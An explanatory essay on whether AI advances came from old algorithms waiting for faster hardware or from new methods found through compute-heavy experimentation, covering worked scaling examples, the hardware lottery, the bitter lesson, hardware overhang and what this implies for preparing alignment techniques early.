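# Old ideas waiting for hardware, or new ideas found with it: what drives AI progress, and what it means for preparing alignment techniques

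## What does it mean for an AI advance to wait for hardware?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do tasks which otherwise require human thought, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Advances in AI have tended to follow falls in the price of computing, and there are two explanations for this. One is that the decisive ideas already existed, but machines were too slow to run them. The other is that faster machines let researchers run the experiments that led them to the ideas. Hardware is a cause of progress in both explanations, but they differ on whether researchers already had the method before a breakthrough and lacked only a machine able to run it.

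An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can follow step by step. Most current AI algorithms work on neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, each layer multiplies and adds, and the last layer produces an output, such as the label "cat". During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, many millions of times. A training method has several parts, including the layout of the layers, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the weights' starting values. A published description may specify some of these and leave others open.

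Compute means the computation a job uses, or the hardware that supplies it. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one finished model, and experimental compute is the number used in trial runs during research, including failed ones. The research institute Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its estimates of OpenAI's costs. It counts only the run that produced the released version of a model as the final run, and excludes the "derisking runs" that prepare for it.

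The gap between the two can be wide. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to final runs. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, but also for synthetic training data and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more during research, while engineers debug or restart failed jobs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Still, these companies seem to spend more on finding out what to train than on training it.

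### The two explanations

A **shelved algorithm** is a method published in essentially its later form that became useful only when hardware could run it at sufficient scale. **Compute-enabled experimentation** is the discovery of methods through trials that would have been too slow or expensive on earlier hardware. In this second case, the method, or an essential part of it, did not exist until researchers had the compute to run those trials.

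Suppose a laboratory has 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute. If a known method needs a single training run of 10²² FLOP, the laboratory has a thousand times too little compute to use it. Now suppose that a good method needs only 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, but researchers must try ten thousand variants to find it. The search takes 10²² FLOP, so the laboratory can run only ten of the ten thousand trials, even though it could train the finished model ten times if it already knew the method.

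In both histories, the breakthrough arrives when budgets reach 10²² FLOP, so a chart of progress against hardware would look the same. But if the search was the obstacle, the laboratory then has ten thousand times the compute that one run of the new method requires. This is a hardware overhang, meaning that available hardware far exceeds what the best method would need once someone found or tried it.

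The answer matters to people who work on alignment, which means trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because they want techniques ready before the systems that need them exist. If AI methods can be invented before the hardware that makes them useful, perhaps alignment techniques can be too. But if methods mostly come out of experiments on large machines, much of the alignment work may have to wait for those machines.

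The scale at which an idea helps does not show where the idea came from. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts advances in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by how their benefit changes with compute. A compute-independent advance beats its predecessor by a similar margin at low and high compute. A compute-dependent one helps little, or does harm, at low compute and helps a great deal at high compute. Even so, the paper adds, researchers may often first identify a compute-dependent advance in small experiments. The distinction also matters in its own right, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured gain in language-model methods to the growth of compute rather than to a long series of inventions.

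### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the explanations apart in a particular case.

| Question | Answer if the method was a shelved algorithm | Answer if it came from compute-enabled experimentation |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone written the method down in workable form beforehand? | Yes | No, or only in part |
| Would today's method have worked on the old hardware? | No | Often yes |
| Would the old method work on today's hardware? | Yes, as published | No, or poorly |
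| How many trials lay between the idea and its success? | Few | Many, at a price that earlier machines put out of reach |

If today's method runs well on the old hardware, it did not need better hardware, and the shelved-algorithm account fails for that case. If it runs badly, both accounts remain possible, because researchers with large machines often find methods that need large machines. Running the old method unchanged on new hardware is more informative, because success would show that the published method was already complete.

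Counting trials only helps if we also know how much compute each one needed. A thousand failed attempts are evidence of compute-enabled experimentation only if earlier machines could not have run them. If each would have taken an afternoon on a 1990 workstation, the field lacked people or patience. A low count can also mislead, because compute can lead to a discovery after few failures. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes methods whose advantage over their rivals grows with compute, so that even a clumsy version clearly wins on a large machine. Its example is the transformer, the network design behind current language models. If nobody had found it before 2026, a terrible implementation might be 100 times better than the older design instead of 1,000 times better, and researchers would hardly need a careful series of trials to notice.

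### Why an old paper is not enough

Publication dates are the easiest evidence to collect, but they exaggerate the case that algorithms were waiting for hardware. An old paper may contain the core idea without the details that made it work.

*The Implementation Lottery* (2026), a paper about automated systems that propose and test research ideas, names and measures this difficulty. A description of a mechanism leaves choices to whoever writes the program, so the evidence for an idea varies with the program. In the paper's illustration, twelve programs written from one description scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 test items. That is a difference of two items, too small to change whether an idea is accepted or rejected. But those programs used the learner's baseline settings, which presumably already worked. Someone implementing a neural-network paper in 1990 had much less to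 start from.

Starting weights show how much one open choice can matter. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, a commentary on remarks by the researcher Ilya Sutskever, explains that wrong starting weights limit a model's final performance even when the data and infrastructure are perfect. An old paper with the right network but the wrong starting weights could therefore give poor results on any hardware. Someone who tries the network again today may well use good starting weights out of habit, see it work, and conclude that it had only needed a faster chip.

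Theory would not always have supplied the missing details. In the Manning textbook chapter *What is deep learning?*, François Chollet describes deep learning as a hands-on field "in which ideas are proven empirically more often than theoretically". Where that holds, researchers find the details through trials, which require compute.

Many advances therefore fall in between, as old ideas that new experiments made workable. Mixture-of-experts is an example. This kind of network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component that sends each piece of the input to only one or two of them, so the network can hold far more weights without a matching rise in computation. Sanderson and colleagues trace the foundations to 1991, but write that its success in modern language models depended on later innovations, above all techniques for running many experts in parallel across many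 chips. Methods for sharing work evenly among the experts also contributed, though researchers dispute whether they are necessary. Mixture-of-experts could be classed as a shelved algorithm based on the date of its first paper, or as a recent discovery based on the engineering papers. It seems better to ask of each part whether anyone had it before and whether finding it took experiments that older machines couldn't run.

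### Other things an advance may have waited for

Hardware is one input among several. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) list data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computing cycles, network facilities and time among the resources needed to build and run an AI system. Any of these can be the one in short supply.

The best-known argument that AI advances wait for data comes from Alexander Wissner-Gross's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, which compares the ages of the key algorithm and the key dataset behind six celebrated results. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its planning algorithm was fourteen years old and its collection of 700,000 grandmaster games was six. When Google's GoogLeNet came close to human performance at classifying objects in 2014, it used a variant of a network design proposed twenty-five years earlier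 and a set of labelled images that had been available for four. Across the six cases, the algorithms were about eighteen years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that key algorithms often lie latent in the literature until a good dataset becomes available, which is the shelved-algorithm account with data in place of hardware.

Six selected cases are weak evidence, and the timing has a more ordinary explanation. People tend to assemble a dataset for a task when they think the task is nearly within reach, so recent datasets will precede breakthroughs whatever the bottleneck was. The systems also ran on recent machines, so a table of hardware ages might look just as striking. Five of the six entries, all but Deep Blue, list a variant of the old algorithm, and the essay does not discuss how much work separated the variant from the original. For example, IBM's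 Watson, the *Jeopardy!* champion of 2011, used a variant of the same mixture-of-experts idea from 1991.

Face detection is a clearer example because it needed relatively little processing power. Around 2001, three algorithms solved the problem about equally well, though textbooks now mention only the one by Viola and Jones. In HLF Foundation's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros credits the advance to the realisation that the algorithms also had to learn from pictures without faces, rather than to any of the three algorithms. If he is right, neither hardware explanation applies.

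A change of dataset can also make the tests misleading. Anyone who runs an old method on a new machine will be tempted to train it on a new dataset too, and may then attribute to the hardware an improvement that came from the data. A fair comparison uses the same dataset on both machines.

Software and researchers' attention are harder to hold constant. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. An idea may therefore wait for a programming tool even when fast enough chips already exist. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which a family of methods wins recognition, more researchers adopt and tune it, and its results improve because of that extra work. If the recognition came from one early success on new hardware, the later gains are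 due partly to the hardware and partly to the additional researchers, and counting trials will not separate the two effects.

### An early list of the questions

AI Impacts, a group that studies how to forecast AI development, set out many of these questions in *Research topic*, an agenda on hardware and software. The agenda gives rough estimates of the hours each project would take and of its value, scored out of ten. The group wanted to know what evidence to use in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. Trends in chips are quite informative if hardware drives most progress, but forecasters need other evidence if software does.

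The agenda's first question is whether hardware and software can substitute for each other, so that poor software on a large machine does the same job as good software on a small one. If they substitute smoothly, "waiting for hardware" is a matter of degree, because better software would have made the advance possible sooner. AI Impacts found such substitution plausible but listed ways the idea might fail. For example, performance might depend too much on training data, or on exactly which kind of hardware and software had improved.

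Two of the most time-consuming projects on AI Impacts' agenda combine one era's hardware with another era's understanding of AI. In the first, researchers take a problem that people worked on in the 1980s and solve it again on 1980s hardware with a modern understanding of AI, ideally with about as much effort as their predecessors spent. AI Impacts guessed that this would take 2,000 hours, about a working year, and rated the project 9 out of 10. The second, also estimated at 2,000 hours and rated 8 out of 10, gives modern hardware to somebody with a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks. Such people are scarce, so AI Impacts suggested students whose education is "incomplete in the right ways". A shorter project, estimated at 80 hours, is to look for existing examples of such combinations, such as recent chess programs written to run on very little hardware.

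The project with the students may not separate the two explanations, because a student with an old textbook, a modern machine and a year to spend will run experiments. If the student reaches modern performance, the textbook may have held the whole method, or the machine may have let the student discover the rest. A test for a shelved algorithm has to keep the method as published and change only the hardware. The looser version measures how quickly easy experimentation can make up for missing knowledge, which is also of interest. Researchers have since run old methods on new hardware and new methods on old hardware, and what each result shows depends on whether the method stayed fixed.

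The agenda also directly addresses whether advances in hardware encourage advances in software, the question behind compute-enabled experimentation. It proposes interviewing researchers, who would probably have noticed the effect in their own work, and searching for applications whose hardware stayed constant for years and then jumped. AI Impacts rated that search 4 out of 10, expecting such cases to be hard to find and hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) still included working out how much of each year's improvement in a single narrow area came from hardware. An undated companion list, AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations*, suggests starting with chess and SAT solving, the search for values that make a logical formula true. It also includes finding the ratio of the field's spending on hardware to its spending on researchers, which would help to show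 whether an advance had been held back by a shortage of hardware or of researchers.

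## Why would a sound idea go unused until hardware improved?

Researchers set a sound idea aside when the machines they have make it look bad. The method may do nothing useful below a certain size, or it may work but perform worse than a rival method on every available machine. It may also need hardware that nobody makes.

### When a method needs a minimum scale

In the simplest case, the network has more weights than the computer's memory can hold, so it can't produce any result, good or bad.

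A small version of a sound idea may also run but learn the wrong thing. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, describes how this might happen. A network can reduce its errors on arithmetic by memorising sums, and if it sees only a few, memorising them is simpler than learning to add. With enough sums in the training text, the memorised table would grow so large that a general procedure for addition is simpler. This is a conjecture about why large networks behave as they do, but if it is right, a small trial would show only memorisation, and researchers would not learn from it what a larger one could do.

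Some apparent thresholds in performance come from how a task is scored. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) considers a task of r steps that counts as correct only if every step is right. If each step has probability q of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the whole answer is correct with probability q^r. On a 20-step task, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the success rate from about one in a million to 1%, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 lifts it to 82%. Scoring each step would have shown steady progress, but a researcher who counted only correct final answers would have seen almost none during the first improvement. So the meaning of an old report that a method didn't work depends on what the researchers measured.

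### When performance curves cross

A method can also work at small scale and still be the wrong choice there. Suppose method A has an error of C^−0.05 and method B has an error of 2 × C^−0.10, where C is compute in arbitrary units. At one unit, B's error is twice A's, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts A's error by 11% and B's by 21%. The errors are equal when C^0.05 = 2, which gives C = 2^20, or about 1.05 million units, and B has the lower error only above that point.

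| Compute | Error of A | Error of B | Compute A would need to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1.05 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.05 million |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.25 | 954 billion |

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which you would have to multiply the older method's compute to match it. Here the gain from B is C ÷ 2^20, which grows in proportion to compute. It is about a thousandth at 1,000 units, exactly 1 at the crossing and 954 at a billion units. B is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that how good it is depends on how much compute you plan to use.

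A researcher limited to 1,000 units of compute would run both methods and find B's error 42% higher. She would also find that A needs less than one unit to match B's result at 1,000, and would conclude that B wastes more than 99.9% of what it uses. That is correct at her scale, and she would be right to use A for anything she wanted to build that year.

A more careful researcher would test both methods at 10, 100 and 1,000 units. She would see B's disadvantage shrink from 78% to 59% to 42%, and could extend the two trends to estimate where they meet. But the crossing is a thousand times beyond her largest run, so small measurement errors would shift her estimate a lot. If she measured B's exponent as 0.08 instead of 0.10, while getting its error at 1,000 units right, she would put the crossing at about 108 million units. Even with perfect measurements, she would wait twenty years for B to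 catch up if her budget doubled every two years.

Real comparisons are messier. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 language models of ten designs. The smallest version of one design, the Evolved Transformer, scored 57.1 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 56.9 for the standard transformer. At the largest size, it scored 78.3 against 81.5. The first gap could easily be noise, but the second is less likely to be. Most of the alternatives matched or beat the standard transformer at predicting text when small, but fell behind as they grew. The standard design improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best at every level of compute.

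A method that does worse with little compute can do better with more, as a comparison of two kinds of language model shows. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, predicts each word from the words before it. A diffusion language model learns to restore words hidden at random. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on small, fixed collections of text. With the amount of compute suited to a single pass through the text, diffusion did far worse, with a prediction error of 10.65 against 7.07. After hundreds of passes, its best error was 3.55, against 3.71 for the best autoregressive model. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also found that diffusion overtook autoregression, earlier with larger models and later with more text.

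Much of this crossing depended on weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights during training and so discourages memorising. With the usual amount, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced diffusion's advantage, with an error of 3.60 against 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With much stronger decay, the autoregressive model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. These are roughly equal, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound and the model's true error may be lower. The earlier crossing was real for the recipes that people had compared, but tuning the autoregressive model better removed most of it.

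Tuning can also hide an advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) studied optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights. The fastest new ones were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the advantage stays at about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion weights if settings such as the size of each adjustment change correctly as the model grows. Both disputes support the warning in *ScAn-Bench* (2026) that implementation choices can substantially change the conclusions of scaling studies.

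### The hardware lottery

The worked example treats compute as a single quantity, but a machine can do plenty of arithmetic and still suit a method badly. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker argues that ideas have often succeeded or failed because of how well they suited the available hardware.

Her earliest case is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable computer he designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because he had difficulty making parts with enough precision. The idea went unused for about a century, until suitable electronic components arrived, and the engineers who used them rediscovered the stored program and conditional branching rather than taking them from his design.

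Neural networks are her main example. Training them consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and a machine can do many of these multiplications at once. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is good at long sequences of complicated instructions, but its single channel to memory becomes a bottleneck. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for games and animation, do many simple calculations in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

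The Connection Machine of 1985 and several other specialised machines of the time suited LISP and Prolog, programming languages for manipulating logical statements. Neural networks were awkward to write in those languages, and Hooker finds no clearly suitable alternative before Matlab in 1992.

She thinks similar lotteries are still going on. Capsule networks, a proposed design for computer vision, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs, because their unusual operations don't reduce to multiplying grids of numbers. Diffusion language models face a software version of the problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, say that switching to them entirely is impractical today, partly because engineers have built the system for training and running language models around predicting the next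 word.

Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical rules, is a case that limits the argument. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, it had suitable programming languages and machines, and most of the field's researchers worked on it. Good tools may have kept it popular, but by Hooker's own account it has yet to succeed. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to show that an idea lost the hardware lottery, because someone must show that it would have won on different hardware. People could check this for neural networks because the hardware eventually arrived, but nobody yet knows whether capsule networks are a missed opportunity or just a poor idea.

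### The bitter lesson

A lottery could favour any kind of idea, but Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use ever more computation keep winning over the long run. The two main ones are search, which means trying many possibilities, and learning. Researchers tend to work as though their compute were fixed, so they improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress then plateaus, and a more general method overtakes the system once computing is cheaper. In the worked example, A is the system with built-in human knowledge.

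Sutton draws the pattern from four fields. In 1997 a program using deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for features researchers had chosen, such as edges.

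The essay's four successes do not show how often the pattern holds, because it does not list general methods that got much more compute and still performed poorly. The successful methods also kept some built-in knowledge. Sutton acknowledges this for vision, where networks use convolution. Convolution applies the same small pattern-detector everywhere in an image, so it assumes that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

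Some independent evidence supports the claim that built-in assumptions help most at first. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compares vision networks by how closely they resemble the primate visual system. Designs with strong built-in assumptions resembled it most closely when training data was scarce, but their lead shrank as data increased. This resemblance is only indirect evidence of which design performs best.

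The bitter lesson is also weaker support than it may seem for the idea that existing algorithms went unused until hardware improved. Sutton writes that building human knowledge into AI systems proved a waste of time once computing was plentiful and "a means was found" to use it well. If someone still had to find that means, at least part of the method was missing when the hardware arrived.

### Why general methods were neglected

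Gwern's *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* explains why neural networks attracted so few researchers, even though they would eventually win. When computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers can always get better results by building in prior knowledge. Nobody can afford to scale up the alternatives, so nobody sees that the current winners will scale badly. A general method like neural networks looks worst, gets little money or attention, and therefore produces few results, which seems to confirm that it is useless. Its supporters' promise that it will work on future computers sounds like wishful thinking. Eventually hardware becomes cheap enough for one researcher with one GPU to set records, and the results are too good to dismiss.

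Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap" and thinks it was unavoidable. He argues that having convolution in the 1970s, or inventing the standard training algorithm earlier, would have sped up progress only a little, because there was so little compute to use them with. But he adds in the same essay that researchers could not have found the right techniques without many failed prototypes, so the delay was not only a matter of known ideas waiting for hardware.

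But a bad method would have the same history. It would do poorly at first, lose its funding and produce nothing, and its supporters could also blame the computers. Gwern comes close to conceding this by asking which graph a sceptic in the 1990s should have believed, and cannot remember one that plotted the performance of neural networks over time. The roboticist Hans Moravec did use hardware trends to forecast, decades ahead, that the first systems somewhat below human level would become feasible in the 2020s. But *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that, as far as Gwern knows, nobody made a quantitative prediction of what GPT-3 would be able to do at its size.

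Funders who believe that better hardware will transform AI can still back the wrong projects. Between 1983 and 1993, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA funded faster chips, supercomputers, robotics and expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of a history of the programme, describes the results as mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature.

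### Telling a shelved idea from a bad one

People remember the neglected ideas that later won, and mostly forget the ones that failed and would fail again today. Tay and colleagues give some examples. The Performer, a transformer variant meant to handle long texts with less compute, did worse than the standard transformer at the smallest size. At the large size, the gap on their measure of text prediction grew from 0.41 to 0.55. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, also started behind, and its language-understanding score fell from 62.0 to 54.1 as it grew. More compute did not help these methods catch up, at least as tested.

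Nobody knows what share of early losers are like B rather than the Performer, because researchers seldom publish failures. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies rarely report which designs they abandoned or why, and that university groups often have only enough compute to test at one small scale. If one early loser in fifty eventually wins, a researcher who revives old ideas should expect 49 failures for each success, though histories of the field will mostly cover the successes.

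The best current remedy is to measure how quickly a method improves with more compute, as well as how good it is. Wang and colleagues ask contributors to compare designs at five budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and fit a curve to the results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues do something similar for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that methods that look better at small budgets can be worse at large ones, and that early results can reveal this. They accurately predicted one training run's performance at 100,000 GPU-hours from its first 50,000.

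That forecast reached only twice as far as its data, while the careful researcher with 1,000 units had to extrapolate a thousandfold. Khatri and colleagues also usually left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, because including them made the fitted curves less stable. A laboratory with only enough compute for that early stage would have had little evidence on which to base a forecast. It seems likely that neural-network researchers in the 1980s were in this position, and that no reasonable test available to them would have settled the question.

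### Hardware overhang

While an idea goes unused, hardware keeps improving, and an overhang can build up. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* points out that if hardware is already plentiful when the first powerful AI system appears, many more will probably follow at once. If the software comes before cheap hardware, powerful systems are expensive and rare at first.

In the worked example, suppose everyone abandons B after the trial at 1,000 units. Budgets grow past 1.05 million units, but A is still improving, so nobody looks at B again until budgets reach a billion. Switching to B then cuts the error from 0.35 to 0.25, an improvement that would have taken 954 times as much hardware with A. A laboratory could instead use the billion units to train about 31 models with B, each as good as the best model A could produce.

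If researchers had instead retried B every few years, they would have switched near the crossing, where the two methods perform equally well, and the benefits would have come gradually as hardware improved. Shelving an idea therefore leaves an overhang only if people keep ignoring it after it has become the better choice, as Gwern's trap would lead them to do. A long search for a method can also leave an overhang, so an overhang doesn't show that the method had been published long before.

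Some people have argued for building AI quickly, before a hardware overhang accumulates that could allow a sudden leap in capabilities. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this proposal. It is unclear how common overhangs are. Heninger (2023) looked for them in other fields in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and concluded that there were none. AI may be unusual, since video games paid for much of the early development of GPUs, when few people were training neural networks on them.

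GPT-3 may be an example of a modest overhang. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, training it took only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system Google DeepMind announced in 2017. The essay concludes that hardware was less of a limit than people were, because few organisations believed a much larger language model would be worth the money.

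## How could more computing power lead researchers to new ideas?

More compute can help researchers find new methods by letting them run more trials. Suppose one design in 1,000 works, nobody can tell which without training it, and each trial takes 10¹⁶ FLOP. A laboratory with 10¹⁸ FLOP a year can run 100 trials a year. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so the laboratory has about a 10% chance of finding a working design that year. On average, its first success would take ten years. With 100 times the compute, it can run 10,000 trials a year, expects ten successes, and has less than one chance in 20,000 of finding none.

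The successful run still uses only 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 1% of the original yearly budget. Someone who reads about it later will notice that the old laboratory could have done it in under four days, and may conclude that the bigger machine was unnecessary. This hindsight problem arises because the search used about a thousand times as much compute as the successful run, and researchers mostly publish only the run.

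Imitators benefit from the same difference. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost, so it would be expected to spend a larger share of its research budget on final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's was about the same, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

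### Quicker feedback

The example treats every trial as a blind draw, but researchers learn from their failures. If each result ruled out half of the remaining designs, ten trials in a row would find the one that works among 1,000. Ten blind trials run at the same time would have a 1% chance of finding it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well people and AI models choose experiments, makes a related point: more time on the same machine allows more rounds of trying something and learning from it, while extra machines only allow more trials per round. A researcher therefore gains more from one fast chip than from many slow ones that do the same total amount of arithmetic.

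On early computers, testing an idea could take a very long time. A commenter in *Request for help with economic analysis related to AI forecasting*, an online forum discussion, recalls hearing of a researcher who carried a stack of punch cards from university to university and ran them whenever a computer was free. The program was something like a simple genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by random variation and selection. It would finish in seconds today, but back then it took months or years to produce results. If this second-hand story is right, the researcher could have tested only a handful of ideas in a career.

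### Reliable comparisons

Two training runs of the same design give slightly different scores because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Suppose a new design is better by one point on average, and each design's runs typically differ from their average by about one point. If a researcher trains each design once, the worse one will score higher about 24% of the time. Averaging 16 runs of each reduces that to about 0.2%, but the comparison takes 32 runs instead of two.

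Researchers who lack the computing power to repeat their experiments may believe in improvements that don't exist. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to replicate reinforcement-learning methods on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The developers of one method, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10–15% on mathematics tests, but the replication found no statistically significant improvement. Two other methods helped on one year's competition problems but not significantly on the next year's. Only one method, DeepScaleR, gave robust gains across the tests.

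A fair comparison also needs runs to tune the older method. Wen and colleagues found that new optimisers gave smaller speedups than their inventors had claimed. They showed that changing one setting in a widely used recipe could make the standard optimiser up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as many of those reported for its rivals. The ranking of two optimisers could also flip more than once towards the end of training, so researchers can't save compute by stopping runs early.

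The hardware researchers use can affect which optimiser performs best in their tests. Another team, working mostly with one to eight GPUs, found that an optimiser called Mars beat one called Muon. Wen and colleagues found the reverse on hardware equivalent to about twelve GPUs, and they attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Larger machines need larger batches to run efficiently, and Muon seems to do better with larger batches.

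### Effects that appear only at scale

Researchers can't get a useful answer from some experiments on a small machine, however often they repeat them. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to know whether a language model could learn to reason from rewards for correct final answers, without human examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company's researchers began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which consistently failed to improve much on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models wrote longer answers but tended to repeat themselves. The researchers then saw substantial gains with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights. The released version's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

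A laboratory that could only train models of up to 16 billion weights would have had good reason to drop the idea. It also couldn't have studied the behaviors that larger models developed as they improved, such as checking their own work and trying other approaches, because the smaller models showed little of them. DeepSeek's researchers list other failures too, including a search method borrowed from Go programs and a scheme for rewarding individual steps of reasoning. Companies rarely publish such lists, though failed runs are part of the computing power a discovery takes, just as the successful run is.

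### Gwern's Catch-22

Gwern describes the history of neural networks as a Catch-22. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive prototypes on existing supercomputers years before cheap gaming GPUs arrived, and those prototypes would have justified more investment. But to find the techniques, they would have had to run many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers. They found what worked only when computing became so cheap that they could fail countless times with almost no funding. Gwern thinks that if they had known the techniques from the start, capabilities would have risen gradually from the 1980s.

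In the worked example, a supercomputer centre might well spare 1% of a year for one promising design, but it would be much less likely to commit ten years to a search in which 999 of 1,000 designs fail. A commenter in the forum discussion similarly argues that few researchers have access to a supercomputer, and those who do won't spend their time on a hundred slight variations of something that has just failed. Once the program runs on a desktop computer, thousands of people can try variations all night.

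Gwern also says that no single early invention would have helped much, which is consistent with the claim about prototypes if a working system needed many techniques at once. According to Gwern, residual networks, which let information skip past layers, appeared in the 1980s "to no effect", and researchers reinvented them in 2015. In this account, the field had plenty of ideas but lacked the computing power to tell the good ones from the bad. So compute could be essential to a discovery even when somebody had already published one of its parts.

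Another commenter in the forum discussion goes further, arguing that computers improved first and innovation followed. Supercomputers of the 1990s could have run large networks, the commenter says, but nobody had code ready that only needed faster computers. The commenter's main example is the choice of a network's starting weights. People had thought very deep networks were impossible to train, but faster machines let them experiment and learn how to set these weights properly. Deep networks then trained faster even on slow computers.

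The missing code is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people write programs for machines they can't use. For an algorithm to count as shelved, someone must have published a workable description of it, but nobody needs to have written the program. The discovery about starting weights is better evidence, because it was useful on old hardware but still came late. But the commenter also says that nothing stopped anyone from making it in the 1990s. If so, researchers may already have had enough computing power for the experiments but no reason to run them.

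### Today's hardware in 2008

Suppose researchers in 2008 had suddenly received today's GPUs. They would have had no transformer, which was first published in 2017, and no recipe for training a large language model. They would still have had to think of experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Some people use this example to argue that researchers' time was the real limit. They expect that reaching something like GPT-3 would still have taken many years, and that researchers who received the recipe instead of the hardware could have had a small working GPT in less than a year.

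Faster computers speed up research only modestly when people's work takes up most of each experiment. If an experiment takes three weeks and training accounts for one of them, a machine a thousand times faster cuts the total from 21 days to just over 14, so the researcher completes only about 1.5 times as many experiments. But this assumes that a person designs and interprets every run. A program can also try a thousand settings automatically and report the best, which takes little more human time than trying one. Faster hardware would help a great deal with that kind of search, but much less with inventing a design that nobody had thought to include.

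The balance also changes when AI does the thinking and coding. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an AI agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. If such agents become common, laboratories will spend less time waiting for people and are more likely to run short of compute.

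### Is judgement the scarce input?

Researchers with good enough judgement need fewer trials. In the worked example, a researcher who could rule out nine in ten of the bad designs in advance would have about a one in 100 chance of success on each trial, and a 63% chance of success within a year. A researcher without that skill would need ten times the compute to have the same chance. So it makes little sense to ask whether judgement or compute mattered unless one was much harder to get.

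Jaffe and Sherburn measured judgement this way, as a multiplier on experimental compute. People and AI models described experiments on eight research problems, and the same AI coding agent carried them out on one GPU for up to 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the baseline, which was the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. OpenAI's o1, an older model, did so much worse that the experts needed only an estimated 7% of its compute to match its final score.

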